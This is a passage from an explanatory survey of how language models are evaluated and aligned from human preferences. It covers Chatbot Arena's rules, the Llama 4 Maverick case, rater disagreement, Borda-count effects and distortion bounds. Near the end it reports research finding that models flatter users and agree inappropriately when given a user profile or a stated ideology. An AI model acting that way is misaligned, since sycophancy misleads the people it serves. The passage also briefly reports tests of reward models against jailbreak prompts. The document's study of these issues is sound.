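Companies whose models appear more often also collect more prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received about 30%.

To measure the value of this data, they trained several versions of a model on the same total amount of data. As the share from Chatbot Arena rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model had improved at the kind of question people ask on the site rather than in general.

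Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But a close correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that both scores will rise together when a developer trains for one of them.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. It said larger companies submit more models because they develop more.

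### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 after a version called Maverick had done very well on the leaderboard, but the highly rated model was not the one Meta released (Willison, 2025). In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the rated model was customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the rated model's comparisons, added the released model to the site and announced policy changes.

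The customised model's votes may have been entirely genuine. The ranking was misleading because it described a model that the public couldn't use.

### The rules in late 2026

Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a rating before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the rated and released models are identical. If they differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it. These rules would have applied to the Maverick case.

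Arena still lets developers test several versions anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a version during testing. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of versions tested at a time to, for example, three. Arena has adopted neither proposal, and its only stated limit is the capacity of its system. It now keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as they also recommended.

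Arena labels a model "preliminary" if its developers tested it anonymously before release, and keeps the label until the model has enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to use such a label only when more than ten models were tested in parallel, and promised 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models, but Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

Arena says it usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments to protect the ranking and users' experience. The 30 April version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) listed extra appearances for new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment, but the newer version omits the example. Arena says it reweights the votes so that differences in how often models appear don't bias the ratings, but reweighting can't equalise how much data each company collects.

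Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents on what happens during use, such as how often users express disapproval or retry a request. These measures depend less on votes, but they can also reward the wrong thing. Until September 2026, the site's "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and getting things right the first time earned no credit.

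## Disagreement between raters and how it is combined

Honest, careful and consistent raters can prefer different answers because they want different things. Someone with a healthy stomach may prefer a short answer about ibuprofen, while someone who has had an ulcer needs the warning about stomach bleeding. Checking the labels more carefully won't remove this disagreement. A developer who trains one reward model on both people's choices combines their preferences, often without deciding how.

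### Who the raters are

Developers have often relied on narrow groups of raters. About 40 contractors supplied the comparisons for InstructGPT, and votes on public sites come from whoever visits. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including groups meant to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States.

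Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words, which limited the effect of length.

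In the survey, most people agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether it matters that a model is aligned with their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not when people could choose any subject, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

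In the United States, even the most popular model ranked first in only 45% of the panels in which it appeared. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone, which is probably right, but the 45% figure doesn't prove it. People sometimes score the same answer differently on different occasions, so the best model could rank first in fewer than half of its panels even if everyone had the same tastes.

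The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model with low average ratings, and groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. In the United States, groups of 100 white participants chose models that did better on average across the whole population than those chosen by representative groups, but left non-white participants worse off.

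All the participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The demographic questions didn't cover political views, so the results don't show how ratings vary with politics. The Community Alignment project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), recruited native speakers in the United States, France, Italy and Brazil, as well as raters in India. The project asked a language model for answers that represented diverse values, since raters can't express disagreement if all the answers take the same view. However, raters had to write their comments in English, which probably excluded many people.

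Raters' expertise can matter as much as their country. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training and 516 other college-educated readers. When AI models worked from prompts and examples, the trained readers preferred human writing by odds of about eight to one, while the general readers preferred the AI writing by nearly two to one. The trained readers also agreed with each other more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

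Lay and expert readers seem to look for different things. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a mainly lay group of readers favoured readable texts with rich sentence structure, while critics and professional writers gave more weight to themes and rhetorical variety. But the two groups sometimes agree. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that once the models had been trained further on high-quality books, experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time and lay judges 69%.

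### Telling disagreement from noise

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic from random variation between raters, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Much of the disagreement in preference data has recognisable causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which raters had disagreed and found that they differed over format, personal taste, whether a model should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better. The original release of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it learns little about these conflicts.

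In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting differences between four annotators who had judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. A program that saw one annotation identified its writer 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Individual habits can therefore be hard to detect in one judgment but clear over many. However, the program may have recognised people's writing style rather than their opinions, and the annotators weren't expressing preferences.

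In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason before answering and one from a model without that training. Two readers of the same pair preferred the same story overall only 52% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.07 across the six questions readers answered about each pair.

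The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in taste. Their best evidence is that one reader chose the reasoning model's story in 48 of 60 pairs (80%), while another did so in only 37%. Someone guessing would almost never choose the same kind of model 48 times, so at least the first reader had a stable preference.

The other evidence is weaker. Readers' overall choices tended to match their answers about particular qualities, such as engagement, but this could happen if they picked a favourite first and then credited it with those qualities. All seven readers agreed on three pairs, but readers who were guessing would still all agree on about one pair in 64. Asking the readers about the same pairs again would be a more direct test.

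The researchers also built an AI judge and tuned it to match human ratings of older stories. It favoured the reasoning model's story in 98% of pairs, while 55% of the human votes went to that model. A developer who relied on this judge would find a near-consensus that didn't exist among the readers.

### What one score does with two groups

Suppose answer A leaves out the ulcer warning and answer B includes it. For 60% of people, A is better by 1 point of welfare because it is shorter. The other 40% are at risk of ulcers, and A is worse for them by 5 points. On average, B is better by 1.4 points:

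0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

But if everyone chooses the answer better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so training favours A even though it does more harm than good.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example about a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts students who need the money.

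Raters' mistakes can improve the combined result. Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from answer A, relative to answer B, and 40% lose 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those who gain choose A σ(1) = 73% of the time, and those who lose choose it only 0.7% of the time. A wins 44% of comparisons, so training favours B, which is better for the group overall. People with little at stake make more mistakes, so their preferences affect the combined result less.

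Disagreement can also leave a reward model with nothing to report. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as follows:

- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, each answer wins half of its comparisons. The fitted model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. It would give the same scores if everyone were indifferent, even though each person in this example has a definite favourite.

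### The hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one set of scores to the judgments of raters with different preferences ranks outputs by Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. When raters compare pairs of outputs, an output's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

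The result follows from a property of the best-fitting scores. If raters compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any values, then for every output a:

Σ σ(s_a − s_b) = Σ P(a over b)

Both sums run over the other outputs b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is its actual number of wins, both per round of comparisons. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

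Other answers can therefore affect the order of A and B. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which is B with a few spelling mistakes. The 60% who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% who prefer B rank them B, C, A. The table shows each answer's average win rate.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – |
| C added | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| C added, and the majority misreport | 60% | 40% | 50% |

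Adding C puts B in first place, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work showing that suitably reweighting the comparisons can protect the fit against such near-copies.

In the last row, people who prefer A pretend to like C better than B, which returns A to first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the method have a reason to misreport their preferences like this.

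Borda count also gives relatively little weight to extreme gains and losses, so it can fail the students who need a grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extreme preferences more weight could also be dangerous, since the people with the strongest preferences may want something harmful. They also prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which output has the highest average welfare, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores do rank outputs correctly by average welfare under some conditions, such as when people's individual deviations from the average follow the same typical distribution for every output.

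### Fairness conditions that training can fail

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked standard reward training against two conditions from the theory of voting:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one output to another, the combined ranking does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it produces that ranking.

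The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. When the developer adds C to the example above, the majority's choices give the order A, B, C, but the fit ranks B first.

Ge and colleagues show that training can fail both conditions if the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. The same weights apply to every pair, so the weights that fit best overall may misorder a pair that every rater ranks the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their counterexample, in which all raters agree on the order of two outputs that differ only very slightly, and reversing that order adds almost nothing to the training loss.

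The counterexample shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The final layer of a reward model does compute a weighted sum, but training can usually change the features as well as the weights, so a real model has more freedom than the one in the proof.

### How much welfare training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far a policy trained on comparisons can fall short of the best average utility. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy.

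Let λ be the rationality parameter, which Gölz and colleagues write as β. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ))

This is 1.08 for λ = 1, 2.5 for λ = 5 and 5.0 for λ = 10. More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

For example, take λ = 5 and suppose that 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from each of the other answers and nothing from A. The minority choose A 99% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The win rates therefore don't distinguish A from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

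Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. For large λ, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can be at least twice as high even without a limit on KL divergence, and with a limit it can grow exponentially.

The KL limit matters because the reward model may have learned about two answers mainly from comparisons with a third. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A or B and a popular answer C. The scores for A and B then reflect how often each beats C, not whether people prefer A to B. If the starting policy almost never produces C, the KL limit keeps the trained policy choosing between A and B, where the scores are least reliable.

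These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare a typical system loses. They also apply to Arena's public rankings, which use the same kind of fit, so the top-ranked model isn't necessarily the one that benefits users most on average.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each output. One version gives each output a mean and a standard deviation, then uses Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions to predict choices. In this model, the standard deviation can represent differences between raters or between the standards they apply.

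The team tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained the reward model without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. The outputs explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the team trained on helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for both together. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two standards without those labels.

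The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of them. Another version predicted a probability for each of several score levels. When the researchers ranked answers by their near-worst scores, this version preferred the harmful answer on 13% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

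Ranking by near-worst scores penalises any answer that raters disagree about, including a useful answer to a controversial question. It also can't recover information missing from the comparisons. If all raters choose between A and B without mistakes, a developer can learn that 40% prefer the ulcer warning, but not that those raters would lose 5 points without it.

### Separate policies for separate groups

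If half of users want one answer and half want another, a policy that treats everyone alike can satisfy only half of them on average, but a policy with information about who is asking can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method that gives every group the same welfare guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

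People belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations, too many to train separately. The method learns from one comparison per user and applies it to all of that user's groups. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning. The comparisons were simulated from the ratings, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing answers.

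The method's guarantee for each group depends on how many comparisons come from that group, so covering a group that contains 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as covering the population as a whole. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, which may require sensitive information about health or religion.

Training a separate reward model for each rater avoids grouping people but needs more data from each person. Each PRISM participant scored only about 46 answers, on subjects they chose. This is probably enough to learn whether someone likes lists, but not what kind of answer they would want in a medical emergency.

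### Voting rules and deliberation

A developer can also choose a voting rule deliberately. Ge and colleagues designed one that satisfies both of their fairness conditions, building on Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the usual linear fit, though its efficiency with many outputs is still an open problem. Such rules protect majorities and unanimous preferences, but they don't measure how much each person gains or loses. In the ibuprofen example, a majority vote between A and B still leaves out the ulcer warning.

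The order in which voters see the options can also distort the result. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, consider voters who approve an acceptable option only if they haven't already seen one they prefer. Suppose two voters prefer project a, three prefer project b, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, b wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees a first, a wins by five to three. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that no approval-based rule is immune to such effects unless it ignores the votes. Randomising the order helps on average but doesn't guarantee the same result every time.

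Deliberation changes the preferences before anyone combines them. In the ibuprofen example, people at risk of ulcers could explain how much the warning matters to them, and some of the majority might accept a slightly longer answer. Kirk and colleagues note that group discussion may produce different results from asking people one at a time, but they didn't test this.

Discussion takes much longer than clicking, so it would be hard to discuss each of 60,000 comparisons. Confident speakers may also pull the group towards their own view. Deliberation seems better suited to deciding a general rule that raters or an AI judge could then apply, such as when to include a warning.

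### One model or many

The best argument for a single model is that people share many standards. PRISM's participants largely agreed that answers should be factual and helpful, regardless of their values. Someone's politics doesn't change the maximum safe dose of ibuprofen, and a developer shouldn't relax limits on help with weapons for users who dislike those limits. A single model is also cheaper to train and easier to check, since a reviewer doesn't have to look for faults that appear only for one group.

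A single model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It could include the ulcer warning in one sentence, or ask whether the person has ever had an ulcer. Either might serve both groups better than A or B, but training on the comparisons can't lead to such an answer if raters never see anything like it. Compromise is harder in some disagreements, such as when one user wants a model that argues about politics and another wants one that stays neutral.

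Personalisation could also increase flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models more often agreed inappropriately when they had a profile of the user. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a stated political ideology shifted models' answers towards that ideology more than any other biographical detail did. These models adapted without a separate reward model for each user. A reward model trained on one person's approval could strengthen the tendency, with no ratings from people with other views to counteract it.

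One safeguard is to let personal information change an answer only when it changes what is true or useful for that person. A history of ulcers should change advice about ibuprofen, but a belief that it is harmless should not. This rule is harder to apply to political and moral questions, where people disagree about what counts as a useful answer.
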